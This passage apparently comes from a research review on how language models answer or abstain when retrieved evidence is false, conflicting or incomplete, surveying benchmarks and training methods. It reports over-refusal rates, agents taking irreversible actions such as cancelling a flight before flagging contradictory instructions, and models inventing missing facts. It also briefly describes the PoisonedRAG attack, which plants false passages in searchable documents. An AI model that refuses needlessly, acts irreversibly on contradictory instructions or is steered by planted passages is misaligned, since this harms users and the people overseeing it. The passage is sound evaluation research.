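The person asking wants to know who sang the song and cares about the passage only as a way to find out. A false answer may also be harder to doubt when it cites a source.

Attackers also plant some false passages. Setiawan cites a 2025 study of an attack called PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90% of the time by adding five passages per question to the searchable documents. A test that rewards models for following any fluent passage gives developers no reason to defend against such attacks.

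#### Which errors a model could catch

The two benchmarks use different kinds of error. FaithEval's false contexts contradict common sense or well-known facts, so a model often has good reason to doubt them, but the benchmark gives credit for answers that follow the context. In GRAB-RAG, models are supposed to doubt the evidence, but the errors are mostly about facts that the tested models don't know.

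Ming and colleagues found that larger models weren't necessarily more faithful to the context. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for made-up or unsupported answers, reports that models given FaithEval's false contexts often fell back on common knowledge. FaithEval scores this as an error, though many users would welcome it.

When a model has reason to doubt a passage, the best reply gives both the passage's answer and the model's own, as in "The passage names Anne Archer, but I think the singer was Tami Lynn." The system in *Don't Pick a Winner* allows this by reporting the documents' answer and the model's belief separately. Neither FaithEval nor GRAB-RAG gives a model credit for explaining the discrepancy.

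When the model has no reason to doubt a passage, the fault lies with the document or the search, and the most the model can do is name its source. GRAB-RAG's figures therefore show how easily one bad passage can mislead a system built on a small model. They show less about the model's judgement, since it often had no way to detect the error.

### When the passages disagree

The task would be much fairer if a second passage named Tami Lynn, because a model can notice that two passages disagree without knowing which is right. RefusalBench's contradiction category and several other benchmarks test this, but GRAB-RAG doesn't.

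*LIT-RAGBench* uses invented companies and people, so a model can't answer from memory, and provides at least eight documents per question. It creates contradictions by editing the relevant documents for three of its Japanese questions, then translates these items into English. A model could pass by abstaining or by pointing out the contradiction.

Claude Sonnet 4 caught all three contradictions, while many of the other 14 models relied on one source without checking it against the others. But three items are too few to rank models, because a model that catches half of all contradictions would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three. Claude Sonnet 4 did far worse on the contradictions in RefusalBench's ten-passage set.

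Claude Sonnet 4 was also the most cautious of the 15 models. On questions with enough evidence, it abstained 14.8% of the time in Japanese and 37.0% in English. Some of its success on contradictions may come from this general caution.

#### Product listings that contradict themselves

*EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test, in which 426 of the 3,182 questions have conflicting evidence. The questions are about products in Chinese shopping livestreams, and the evidence includes images, video, speech and text. The researchers created each conflict by editing the product text to disagree with another source. In one example, a measurement is 52 cm in the size chart but 55 cm in the edited product details. In 370 of the 426 cases, some of the evidence is also missing.

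The model has to choose one of four replies, describe the state of the evidence, cite its sources, identify any pair of sources that conflict, and indicate whether it is abstaining. The table gives results for six of the ten models tested, with conflict detection measured by F1 score.

| Model | Conflict detection | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should have answered | Correct state of evidence |
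|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.9% | 97.0% | 16.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 96.6% | 20.2% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 19.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% | 74.6% | 21.4% | 31.5% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 51.2% | 55.7% | 32.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 14.7% | 22.6% | 27.2% | 26.4% |

The best models are good at finding these conflicts, and they don't do this by refusing more often. Qwen3-Omni-30B, an open-weight model, missed most of the conflicts but refused more answerable questions than GPT-5.5 did.

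Models may do worse in ordinary use for two reasons. First, the required format has a field for conflicting sources, which prompts the model to look for them. Second, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the questions and draft labels. People checked every item and accepted 93.7% unchanged, but the items may still suit those two models. However, Claude Opus 4.7 had no part in generating the items and scored nearly as high at detecting conflicts.

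Shan and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.5 chose the right reply on 86.8% of questions but correctly described the evidence on only 38.5%. This is less serious than it sounds, because most of the errors were on answerable questions. GPT-5.5 misdescribed the evidence on about 1,960 questions, and only 668 questions call for abstention. The format distinguishes between complete evidence and evidence that is missing a source but is still enough to answer the question, and more than half of all questions are of the second kind. Confusing these two states matters less to a shopper than overlooking a conflict about a jacket's size.

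### Conflicts that the sources can settle

A model doesn't need to abstain every time sources disagree. Two sizes might belong to different versions of a jacket, or two prices to different days. Shan and colleagues told their reviewers to mark a conflict as unresolved only if the sources disagreed about the same fact, product and specification, and the evidence gave no basis for choosing between them.

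*From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) introduces DynamicQA, a dataset that separates facts into static, temporal and disputable ones. These categories can help identify what could settle a disagreement between sources. For a static fact, one source may be more reliable. For a temporal fact, each source may have been right when it was written, and the date shows which one to use. For a disputable fact, there may be no better source.

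Here is how this could work with the Harlow evidence.

| Disagreement | What settles it | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The annual report gives $10 million, and an anonymous blog gives $900 million. | The report is the better source. | "$10 million." |
| The 2023 report gives $12 million, and the 2024 report corrects this to $10 million. | The later report replaces the earlier figure. | "$10 million, after a correction." |
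| Page 4 gives $10 million and page 31 gives $12 million for the same year. | Nothing in the report does. | "The report gives both figures." |
| Two analysts disagree about whether Harlow is well run. | No document could do so conclusively. | A summary of both views |

RefusalBench includes items like the one in the first row, and scores answering them as correct. A test that treated every disagreement between sources as a reason to abstain would penalise models for reading the sources well.

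Models may not weigh sources this way, however. Setiawan cites a 2024 study by Wan, Wallace and Klein, which found that language models choose evidence for its relevance to the question and not for its credibility. Search components also rank passages by topic, so a false passage can rank as high as a true one. An anonymous blog post titled "Harlow's 2023 revenue" might therefore influence a model more than page 31 of an annual report does.

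### Conflicting evidence in fact-checking

AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checkers have examined, includes conflicting evidence that nobody planted. Earlier datasets usually allowed three verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough evidence. *AVeriTeC* (2023) added a fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) explains in its instructions for human raters that this verdict is for claims with both supporting and refuting evidence.

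*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In November 2020, an American politician said that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions did fall from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. These figures can all be true, but the claim leaves out the recent rise. The useful response is to give the figures and explain how the claim could mislead, since neither a better source nor a refusal would help the reader.

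Automatic systems have done very badly on this verdict. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports F1 scores near zero across several prototypes and attributes them to a lack of examples, since fewer than 7% of the training claims have this label. In a competition on 1,000 new claims a year later, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 for either this verdict or "not enough evidence".

Those results are weak evidence about leading models. The 2025 rules restricted teams to models with downloadable weights that could run on a single graphics processor in about a minute per claim. Only 1.7% of the test claims, about 17, had the conflicting label. The selection method probably made that label rarer, because annotators are most likely to differ on mixed evidence and the organisers kept a claim only if two annotators reached the same verdict, with one further attempt if they didn't.

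#### One small model in detail

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 to check 100 AVeriTeC claims. It got 65% of the verdicts right when it had only the annotators' evidence to search, but 36% when it had to search the full collection of archived web pages. Only six claims had the label "conflicting". With the full collection, the system got one of them right after a single search, and two when the model could choose its own searches.

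Six claims are too few to establish a rate, but the study also shows how a simple rule can catch unsupported verdicts of conflict. The model labelled each passage as supporting or refuting the claim. A program then changed the verdict to "not enough information" if the model had answered "conflicting" without finding passages on both sides, or had given a different verdict despite finding them. With the annotators' evidence, this rule changed five verdicts, all of which had been wrong, and three of the replacements were right.

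The model also struggled to use information about a source's quality. For four claims, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators treated this as refuting the claim, but the model abstained because the passages didn't discuss the alleged event itself. Pavlíček and colleagues describe the model's standard of proof as stricter, and note that neither standard is unreasonable. A satirical origin doesn't prove that an event never happened, but it removes the only reason to believe it did.

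## Evidence that is true but incomplete or too general

A passage can mislead a model without containing any error. Suppose a user asks which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited condition that raises the level of fats in the blood, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, a group of diseases that includes the inherited kind. The passage is accurate and relevant, and it narrows the answer to that group, but it doesn't show which disease in the group is correct.

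*CLADE* uses this example to study passages that are less specific than the question. RefusalBench calls this flaw a granularity mismatch, and the leading models of 2025 rarely identified it correctly. Such passages are fairly common. The researchers searched Wikipedia articles and research abstracts about 574 drugs for 3,444 facts about which diseases each drug treats or is unsafe for. The text gave the exact disease for 22.5% of the facts, only the family it belongs to for 13.3%, and neither for 64.2%.

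### Exact names, family names and silence

The researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about these drugs. Each lists five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell", which counts as abstaining. Each question comes with one of three kinds of passage.

| Passage | What it would contain for lovastatin | Questions | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | "familial hyperlipidemia" | 300 | Answer |
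| Family-only | "hyperlipidemia" | 256 | Abstain |
| Silent | A description of the drug with neither name | 300 | Abstain |

Where possible, the wrong options were close relatives of the right answer in a medical classification, so that a family name alone wouldn't identify the answer. The main analysis uses the 481 questions where all four wrong options were relatives.

The three groups of questions involve different facts, and some facts are better known than others. Even without a passage, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.1% of the family-only questions and 59.4% of the silent ones. To allow for this, the researchers also asked every question without a passage and calculated a page effect, which is the change that the passage makes. If *y* is 1 when the model abstains and 0 when it answers, the page effect for a question is *y*<sub>passage</sub> − *y*<sub>none</sub>. Their main measure is

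Δ = (average page effect on family-only questions) − (average page effect on silent questions).

Compared with no passage, a silent passage raised abstention by an average of 28.5 percentage points across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a family-only passage raised it by 14.7. Δ, the second increase minus the first, is −13.8 points, with a 95% interval from −20.3 to −7.5. Including the family name therefore removed about half of the increase in abstention.

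Of those 13.8 points, 7.7 came from wrong answers and 6.1 from right ones. When the models answered from a passage that named only the disease's family, they were right 45% to 59% of the time, compared with 84% to 95% when the passage named the disease itself.

Some of the wrong answers may be defensible, though. For one question about what the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats, the passage mentions only pneumonia, and the expected answer is *Klebsiella* pneumonia. Two of five models chose Legionnaires' disease, which the researchers acknowledge the drug does treat, although their database omits it. The other three chose "pneumonia caused by gram negative bacteria", and *Klebsiella* is a gram-negative bacterium. The passage didn't establish any of these answers, so the models should have abstained, but a doctor might not call their answers wrong.

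### Editing the same passage

The page effect corrects for how often a model abstains before it sees a passage. Comparing the two groups of questions still requires assuming that a passage would otherwise have had the same effect on both, which is doubtful. The passages also differed in more than the family name. A silent passage contained only the opening of the drug's article, while a family-only passage also included excerpts around each mention of the family.

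The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on 130 questions whose passages named the right disease. They made two edited versions of each passage. One replaced the disease's name with the name of its disease family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The table shows how often each model abstained.

| Version of the passage | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo 2 7B | Granite 3.1 8B |
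|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the exact name | 27.7% | 6.2% | 23.8% |
| Family name instead | 43.8% | 7.7% | 40.8% |
| Sentence deleted | 70.0% | 18.5% | 56.2% |

On average, the models abstained 17.4 points less often with the family name than with the sentence deleted, although neither version contained the answer.

The paired edits are stronger evidence because the question, the options and the rest of the passage stay the same, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. In the first experiment, Δ was −22.1 points for OLMo 2 and −18.2 for Granite but only −1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the paired edits, Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop of the three, at 26 points, so its earlier result probably reflects differences between the groups of questions.

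The edits don't isolate the family name perfectly, because deleting a sentence also removes anything else it contained, such as the statement that the drug treats something. Keeping the sentence but replacing the name with "a disease" would be a better comparison.

The family name can also be useful evidence. Of the 17.4 points, 12.3 were right answers and 5.1 were wrong. Some wrong options were "cousins" of the right answer, which share its grandparent in the classification but not its parent. Because the edit inserts the parent's name, a model that knows the classification could rule these out. The models may also have remembered more of these facts, since without a passage Qwen2.5-7B got 65.7% correct on facts that Wikipedia states exactly and 39.6% on those it gives only at the family level.

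The researchers found the same pattern in 900 questions about which species eat, hunt, live on or pollinate others. One passage mentions that the caterpillars of the American painted lady butterfly eat pussytoes (*Antennaria*), and all five answer options are species in that genus. All three models abstained without the passage, but two of them picked a wrong species with it. Across the 900 questions, Δ was −14.3 points, and keeping the genus name instead of deleting the sentence cut abstention by 27.7 points. When the passages named only the family, the models were right on only 22% to 28% of the questions they answered, slightly better than the 20% expected from guessing.

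### Size, confidence and instructions

Using a larger model didn't help. Qwen2.5-14B was right on 96.0% of its answers when the passage named the disease, but on 58.4% when the passage gave only the family name, about the same as the 7B version (59.4%).

Filtering by confidence didn't work well either. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% to 87% of the time with named passages but 59% to 72% of the time with family-only ones, where chance is 50%. Qwen2.5-14B gave its wrong answers from family-only passages an average probability of 0.99, so a confidence threshold would let most of them through.

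Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain if the passage named only a broad category of diseases. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on such passages, but also by 14.0 points on passages that named neither a category nor a specific disease. It rose by 9.1 points on passages that named the specific disease, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points. OLMo 2 abstained much more on every kind of passage, while Granite hardly changed. The instruction therefore made some models more cautious without helping them tell a broad category from a specific disease. All of these models are small and fairly old, so a current leading model might follow the instruction better.

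#### What a better response would be

For lovastatin, the most useful reply is "Hyperlipidemia, but the passage doesn't specify which type." The multiple-choice format doesn't allow that reply. When the researchers asked 120 of the questions without options, no model gave the exact disease from a passage that identified only the family, but 17.5% to 45.0% of the replies gave the family. The researchers count naming the family as a failure because they had told the models to abstain if the passage didn't identify the disease. For a user, though, a true but general answer is much better than the wrong disease from the same family.

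A system could also look up the disease family in a medical classification and list its members. For 410 facts where the text named only the family, the list included the right answer 98.5% of the time when the system was given the correct family. Finding that family is harder because a typical drug article mentions five disease families, including those of side effects and other uses. When Qwen2.5-7B chose the family, the list included the right answer for 30.0% of the facts, and the full procedure found the exact disease for 26.8%.

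### When the last fact is missing

Evidence can also be incomplete because it contains only some of the facts needed to answer a question. One question in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. One paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, another identifies the convert as Ali, and a third reports that Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari. The first two paragraphs together identify Ali but not the arbitrator he appointed.

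Li and colleagues gave models different combinations of these paragraphs and added irrelevant ones to keep the total at three. (They also tested the question with no paragraphs.) Before answering, the model had to choose A, to answer now, or S, to seek more information. Its confidence is

*c* = P(A) / [P(A) + P(S)],

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each letter. They then had the model answer ten times from the same evidence and used the share of right answers as its success rate.

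On questions like the one about Ali, the untrained model's confidence rose with each paragraph. After the first two paragraphs, its confidence was 0.71, but its success rate was only 0.06. The model treated each fact as progress towards an answer, even though it could rarely answer correctly without the last one.

#### Training confidence to follow the evidence

To correct this, Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to match its confidence to the success rate, a method they call SuffiCE. If *p* is the success rate, training minimises

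−*p* log *c* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*),

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. After training, the confidence with the first two paragraphs was 0.16.

They trained on many combinations of evidence because confidence can be right on average while ignoring the evidence. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time with partial evidence and 90% with complete evidence, but always has a confidence of 50%. Li and colleagues prove that, for *m* versions of the evidence for one question,

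average squared error = (average confidence − average success rate)² + (1 / 2*m*²) Σ *δ*².

Here *δ* is the change in confidence minus the change in success between two versions, and the sum covers every ordered pair of versions. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.16, so all of the error comes from failing to react to the evidence. A model that Li and colleagues trained only on complete evidence did worse on every measure than one trained on varied evidence. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) also trains models on evidence at several levels of completeness.

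SuffiCE reduced the average squared error by 20% to 60% across four models and three datasets, two of them about medical diagnosis. It also made confidence more useful for choosing which questions to answer. On the 10% of multi-step questions with the highest confidence, 68.9% of the answers were right, up from 55.2% before training.

The benefits carried over only partly to new data. A model trained on medical exam cases and tested on hospital admissions was better than the untrained model at ranking cases by how likely it was to be right. But it was too cautious overall, and its squared error was higher (0.167, compared with 0.124 for the untrained model). An operator would therefore need examples with known answers from its own field.

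SuffiCE also doesn't check whether the evidence is complete. When the last paragraph was present but an earlier one was missing, the success rate and the trained confidence were both high. The model could often find the answer in the last paragraph and guess or recall the missing link.

### Removing one example from a puzzle

Majmudar and Filatova, whose Linguistics Olympiad puzzles came up earlier, use a Question Damage Score to decide which example to delete. For example *j*, the score is

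*D*<sub>Q</sub>(*j*) = the number of questions that need a word that appears in example *j* and in no other example.

A word counts as needed for a question if it appears in the question or its official answer. The example with *hoti* ("is") in the Pali puzzle therefore scores 2. Each puzzle has two altered versions, one without the highest-scoring example and one without a randomly chosen example.

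They call a puzzle structurally unsolvable if the deleted example has a score above zero. The term is strong, because most of the other questions may still be answerable, and sometimes the damaged ones are too. One of the two damaged Pali questions asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*. The puzzle still supplies the words for "king", "village" and "god", so a reader can work out that *hoti* means "is" and use it in the other question. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.88 on this puzzle, or seven of the eight questions, both before and after the deletion, so it must have answered at least one of the damaged ones correctly.

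The table shows how many of the 53 puzzles each model abstained on or gave no output for.

| Model | Original | Random deletion | Targeted deletion | No examples at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Targeted deletion hardly changed the counts, but they cover whole puzzles. A model that answered six of the Pali questions and declined to answer two would have responded sensibly, but the counts would not include it. Scoring each part separately, as Mohammadi does, would be fairer.

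Even with no examples, the models got an average of 15% to 27% of the answers right, so some answers must have come from training or guesswork.

### Does relevance make models answer too soon?

The results on the drug passages and multi-step questions suggest that relevant information makes models more willing to answer, even when it isn't enough to support an answer. The puzzle results don't fit this explanation well. If relevance were the main cause, models should abstain much more often when they have no examples. GPT-5.4 did, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained less often, and Gemini 3 Flash answered every puzzle.

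Partial evidence can improve a model's odds of being right, so being more willing to answer isn't always a mistake. In the paired edits of drug passages, the family name produced 12.3 more right answers and 5.1 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the result is a net gain of 7.2. If it does three times as much harm, which seems more realistic for questions about drugs, the result is a net loss of 3.0. Better odds can't justify more willingness to answer the multi-step questions, because the first two paragraphs raised the model's confidence while its success rate stayed near zero.

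A model can be too cautious overall and still react to the wrong evidence. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three of Li and colleagues' datasets, while Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three. The confidence of the two underconfident models still followed the evidence poorly. On the multi-step questions, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was 0.27 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.43 for Kimi K2.6. Training raised these correlations to 0.72 and 0.63.

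Superficial similarity may explain part of this. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tested how well the share of a question's words that appear in a passage distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On SQuAD 2.0, this share ranked the answerable question higher 99.3% of the time when the unanswerable one was unrelated to the passage, but only 57.3% of the time when it was about the passage. A model that relied partly on shared words would therefore abstain on irrelevant passages and answer from relevant but incomplete ones. The paper also tested 12 open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, that were instructed to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the evidence was insufficient.

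#### A test with current models

The best evidence on current leading models comes from video. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed models a few frames and asked which of two actions happened first. In one example, a lamp is off and a notebook is closed in the early frames. In the later frames, the lamp is on and the notebook is open, so the frames show that both actions happened but not in which order.

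For each of 400 recorded episodes, Feng and colleagues kept the question about the order of two actions the same and chose frames that showed either one action or neither. The frames don't establish the order in either case, so the model should abstain. In 15 of the 16 open-weight set-ups, showing one action instead of neither reduced correct abstention by 19 to 75 percentage points. The remaining model almost never abstained anyway. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the reduction was only 4 to 9 points.

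Relevant evidence therefore affects the leading models too, but much less. They abstained correctly on 91% to 97% of the insufficient inputs in the main benchmark. The prompt made this easier because it included a warning that possibly neither action had happened and an instruction to abstain unless the frames established the order.

The open models sometimes failed even when they identified the gap. Feng and colleagues separately asked six of them whether the frames established each action. Five of the six still gave an order in 69% to 100% of the cases where they correctly reported that only one action was visible. In another example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking noted that no frame showed one of the actions, then answered that the other had happened first. Two more frames from the same video show the opposite order.

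## What makes refusals better or worse: size, reasoning, instructions and training

A developer who wants a model to stop answering from inadequate evidence could use a larger model, let it reason longer, change its instructions, retrain it, or check its answers before users see them. Any of these could reduce missed refusals just by making the model refuse more often, so the measure to watch is discrimination, the difference between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable items.

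### Size

Muhamed and colleagues tested three families of open models on RefusalBench's single-passage set, and the effect of model size was mixed. In the OLMo-2 family, refusal accuracy rose steadily from 5.1% at 1 billion parameters to 19.3% at 32 billion. In the Llama 3.1 family, it was 3.1 times as high at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion. In the Qwen 1.5 family, it stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. Muhamed and colleagues write in their abstract that scale doesn't improve performance, but their results support the narrower conclusion in their discussion, that scale alone doesn't solve the problem.

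The gains in refusal accuracy may partly reflect larger models refusing more often, rather than judging better. A model that refused every item as "missing information" would have a refusal accuracy of about 17% on this set, and the largest OLMo-2 model scores only slightly higher. Llama's answer accuracy fell slightly while its refusal accuracy tripled, and OLMo-2's answer accuracy peaked at 7 billion parameters while its refusal accuracy kept rising.

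In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that size had almost no effect on abstention. The results may differ from RefusalBench's partly because RefusalBench requires the right refusal code, whereas AbstentionBench's judge checks only whether the model abstained. Larger models may be better at choosing a code without being better at noticing that something is wrong. The two tests also use different questions, and many of those in AbstentionBench come without a document.

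#### Agents that complete more tasks

Size is only a rough stand-in for ability. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at ability more directly by testing 17 models as agents, which use tools for jobs such as sending email or booking travel. Each of its 263 pairs of tasks has one version that the agent should carry out and another in which a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment means that it should decline or ask for clarification. In one example, an agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version before summarising it, but the file's metadata gives 2024 and the official registry gives 2025.

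A model passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that acts at random passes at most 25% of pairs on average.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

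Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally good at telling the two versions apart, but Opus was more cautious. Gemini 3 Flash was worse at telling them apart.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to complete tasks. For each model, they calculated the correlation between passing the two versions of a task. The correlation averaged −0.10, so a model was no better at abstaining on the tasks it could complete than on the others. Because this compares tasks within a model, it is weak evidence about whether more capable models abstain better.

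Their comparison of model generations bears more directly on that question. Correct abstention rose by 13 points in the Claude family and 22 in the Gemini family, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at abstaining. Size may explain some of the Claude and Gemini gains, because the study's Claude models ranged from Haiku, the smallest tier, to Opus, the largest, and its only Gemini models were Flash and the larger Pro. The GPT-5 family is a clearer warning that newer models can be worse at abstaining. On tasks it could complete, GPT-5 abstained correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the later GPT-5.5.

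An agent can also refuse correctly but too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

### Reasoning

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) for this, and its refusal accuracy improved by less than one percentage point.

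Kirichenko and colleagues found that training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average.

The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are usually strongest. In three of their datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before each problem's final question. "Harlow fills 30 boxes a day with 12 drills each. How many drills does it pack?" would become "How many drills does it pack?" The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers. When s1.1 had more room to reason, it answered more questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1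 gave mixed results.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts before a definite answer, which suggests that the models sometimes detected the problem and answered anyway. But when the judge counted doubts in the reasoning as abstention, precision fell, because the reasoning also contained doubts about answerable questions. A system that refused at every sign of doubt would therefore refuse more answerable questions.

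The findings from RefusalBench and AbstentionBench are compatible. RefusalBench varied how much one model reasoned, and its prompt listed the reasons for refusing, so refusal was clearly an option, whereas AbstentionBench compared models with different training. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers teaches models to give a definite answer every time. Checkpoints saved after each stage of training the Tülu 3 models support this, since abstention fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

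More recently, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing seven reasoning models with ordinary ones on two benchmarks. The reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, and they wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Better answering could explain part of the larger gap, but the researchers conclude that abstention was also worse. As the title indicates, rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention, so reasoning doesn't seem to inherently harm it.

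It isn't universal either: o4-mini, which discriminated best on RefusalBench's single passages, is a reasoning model.

### Instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) that described situations calling for abstention. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often without a significant loss of precision, though the researchers doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty.

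Instructions seem to work best when the model can already detect the flaw. Mohammadi's one-sentence instruction and the similar one in GRAB-RAG worked well when information was missing, but GRAB-RAG's did much less against planted errors. The instruction in *CLADE* about broad disease categories mostly made the models more likely to refuse.

### Training

Developers usually adjust a model's behaviour in stages after its initial training. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example prompts with good responses and train it to make those responses more probable. An example might pair the contradictory Harlow passage with the response "The report gives two different figures."

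In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt has a better and a worse response. Here the worse one could be "$10 million." Training minimises

−log σ(*β* × (*g*<sub>better</sub> − *g*<sub>worse</sub>)),

where *g* is how much a response's log probability has risen since this stage began, *β* is a constant that sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better response gains on the worse one.

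Muhamed and colleagues compared OLMo-2 models trained only with supervised fine-tuning to versions also trained with DPO. The DPO versions had higher refusal accuracy at every size, and at 7 billion parameters it was 3.4 times as high. They also had higher answer accuracy at every size except 7 billion. A greater tendency to refuse can't alone explain the results where both accuracies rose. It probably explains part of the gain in refusal accuracy at 7 billion parameters, where that gain was largest and answer accuracy fell.

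Muhamed and colleagues conclude that selective refusal is trainable. The comparison supports this but doesn't show which part of the training helped. DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning, so the DPO versions had extra training and data, and they may simply have become better at following the instructions about refusal codes.

In the Tülu 3 checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning and DPO also increased abstention in most of AbstentionBench's scenarios, but abstention on questions whose context lacked a key detail dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. This exception matters because missing details are the flaw that a document-based system is most likely to encounter. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few examples of such questions.

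Adding only refusal examples to the training data wouldn't be a good fix because, as *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) points out, a model can satisfy such training by refusing indiscriminately. The paper's method trains on matched versions of the evidence, so the model must also learn when to answer.

#### Two methods and two standards

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of training a model to refuse. (This is a different team from the one behind *RAG-Stress*.) In R-tuning, the developer finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. In in-context fine-tuning, the developer also adds passages to the training examples. The main version adds irrelevant passages and trains the model to answer correctly if it already knows the answer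 and to refuse otherwise.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Known" questions are those the model could usually answer without passages. The refusal rate for unknown questions can be calculated from the other published rates.

| | Before training | R-tuning | In-context fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, ten irrelevant passages, known questions | 36% | 68% | 27% |
| Refused, ten irrelevant passages, unknown questions | 37% | 76% | 58% |
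| Refused, ten irrelevant passages, all questions | 36% | 72% | 42% |
| Refused, one helpful passage among ten, all questions | 0% | 7% | 23% |

Zhou and colleagues want a model to use its own knowledge when the passages are useless, so they count a refusal as over-refusal if the model knows the answer. R-tuning made over-refusal much worse. In-context fine-tuning reduced it and also taught the model to distinguish known questions from unknown ones, which it had hardly done before.

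The ranking reverses for a system that must answer only from its documents, as RefusalBench requires. Such a system should refuse whenever all ten passages are irrelevant, even if the model could answer from memory. For this system, the difference between the last two rows measures discrimination. R-tuning raised it from 36 points to 65, while in-context fine-tuning lowered it to 19.

Both methods led the model to give fewer correct responses when a helpful passage was present. Before training, the model never refused in that case, and 86% of its responses were correct. That share fell to 83% with R-tuning and 79% with in-context fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues think the trained models refused questions they couldn't answer on their own, even when the passage supplied the answer.

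In-context fine-tuning with helpful passages and no examples of refusal reduced over-refusal to zero, but only because the model stopped refusing altogether.

#### Rewarding the right decision first

*GRACE* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to each prompt and training favours those with higher rewards. Its training data resembles a perturbation test. The researchers ran several search systems on each question and randomly split the results into two halves. In one half, they added any missing supporting passages in place of the lowest-ranked results. In the other, they replaced any supporting passages with distracting ones.

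The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient, after which it may guess. A program then calculates the reward in steps.

1. A response in the wrong format gets 0, and scoring stops.
2. A response in the right format gets 0.5.
3. If the model has correctly judged whether the evidence is sufficient, it gets another 1 point. If not, scoring stops.
4. If it has correctly chosen to answer, it gets further credit for how closely its quotation and answer match the reference.

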